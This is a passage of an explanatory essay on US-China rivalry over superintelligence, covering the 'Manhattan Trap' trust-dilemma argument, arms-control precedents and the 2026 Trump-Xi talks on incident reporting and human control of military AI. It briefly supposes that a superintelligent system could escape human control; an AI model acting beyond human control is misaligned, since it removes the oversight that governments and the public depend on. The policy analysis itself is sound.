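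### Where the argument is weakest

That last expectation may be wrong. Katzke and Futerman say that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. They also did not foresee in 2024 that the leading companies would approach superintelligence, if they are approaching it at all, through the same general models they sell to customers. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would not learn whether the chips were being used to answer emails or to design the next model.

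The payoffs also depend on whether leaders believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If both outcomes are equally bad, an American government concerned with survival will build it. A leader who thinks the technology is safe and the prize is enormous might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that superintelligence, his word for AI, was "almost completely good", according to VOA, the US government broadcaster.

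Many people who talk about a race do not want the race to superintelligence that *The Manhattan Trap* warns against. Sacks, for example, wants the world to run on American chips. He could accept the paper's whole argument and keep all his policies, because *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

### Lead first, or agree while competing

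Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks the United States and China share an interest in strict safeguards against catastrophe, and perhaps even in regulating the pace of AI development. But he considers the Chinese Communist Party power-seeking, so he expects it to be much more willing to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. He therefore thinks even Americans who care only about cooperation should want their country to stay ahead.

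Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's more ambitious version of this plan. They argue that the United States would have to get far ahead without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also need a president who wanted such rules. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

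Smith's version has the same problem with the follower's incentives. If both countries stopped where they are, China would be stuck in second place. A bigger American lead would make a freeze less attractive to China, unless the United States offered something in return.

The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But they had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, while the United States was still well ahead. That ban reduced fallout, which harmed both populations, and didn't require either country to accept a smaller arsenal.

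The other route is to agree on shared dangers while competing over everything else, and the test ban is the better model for it. Jake Sullivan favours something like this approach. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, so that whichever country deploys superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it. This route is limited because rivals agree most easily about things neither of them wants, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon. Perry World House and RAND's collection argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

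### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Before their first meeting, in Beijing in May, Zhang (2026) expected the most important bargaining to be about chips, models, supply chains and technical standards. About two weeks earlier, American regulators had tightened the rules for electronics-testing laboratories in China, and China had protested sharply. The leaders agreed on an alert system for AI incidents only when they met again in Washington in September.

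The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, no Chinese organisation is known to have been a victim of the attack on Hugging Face, and the public information about the channel doesn't show whether Washington would have had to report it.

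A channel also works only if the other side answers, and after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could be the most useful part for safety, since each side could improve its tests without giving up any lead it has. But Bessent only said he expected the exchange, and neither country promised to act on the test results.

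The two leaders discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA found no written statement from the meeting that mentioned the military understanding.

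Biden and Xi had been more precise in 2024, when they said that people should decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon but leaves its main words undefined, so an officer with one minute to approve 100 targets chosen by a machine counts as "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies.

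A country that thinks it is losing has the most reason to break an understanding that humans will control nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating these decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating a launch. If they are right, an American lead could make it harder for China to keep the promise of human control.

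### What neither side gave up

Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent said American limits on selling advanced chips to China would stay. Xi asked for human control of AI, which would place a condition on how people use it but not limit how fast companies develop it. China was expanding its computing power and pressing its industries to adopt AI. Because China is behind, it would also lose its chance to catch up if both sides stopped.

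There is some evidence for each route to cooperation. China agreed to talk while the United States was ahead, as Smith would expect. But the American lead does not explain why an agreement came in September, since the lead seemed to shrink over the summer as strong new Chinese models came out. The July attack on Hugging Face is a more likely reason, because it gave both governments the same thing to worry about. This is an inference from timing, and diplomats may have begun work on the agreement before July.

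Smith could answer that the agreements are weak because the United States is not yet comfortably ahead. The 2026 talks cannot refute this, because nobody has said how large a comfortable lead would be.

China's most concrete restraint of the autumn came from outside the talks. After Beijing drafted its export ban on AI hacking tools in October, several Chinese companies held back their models' abilities or weights. Beijing had its own security reasons for the draft and asked the United States for nothing in return.

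Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Early that month, there was no publicly known further agreement on AI, nor a publicly known definition of the incidents the two governments had promised to report.
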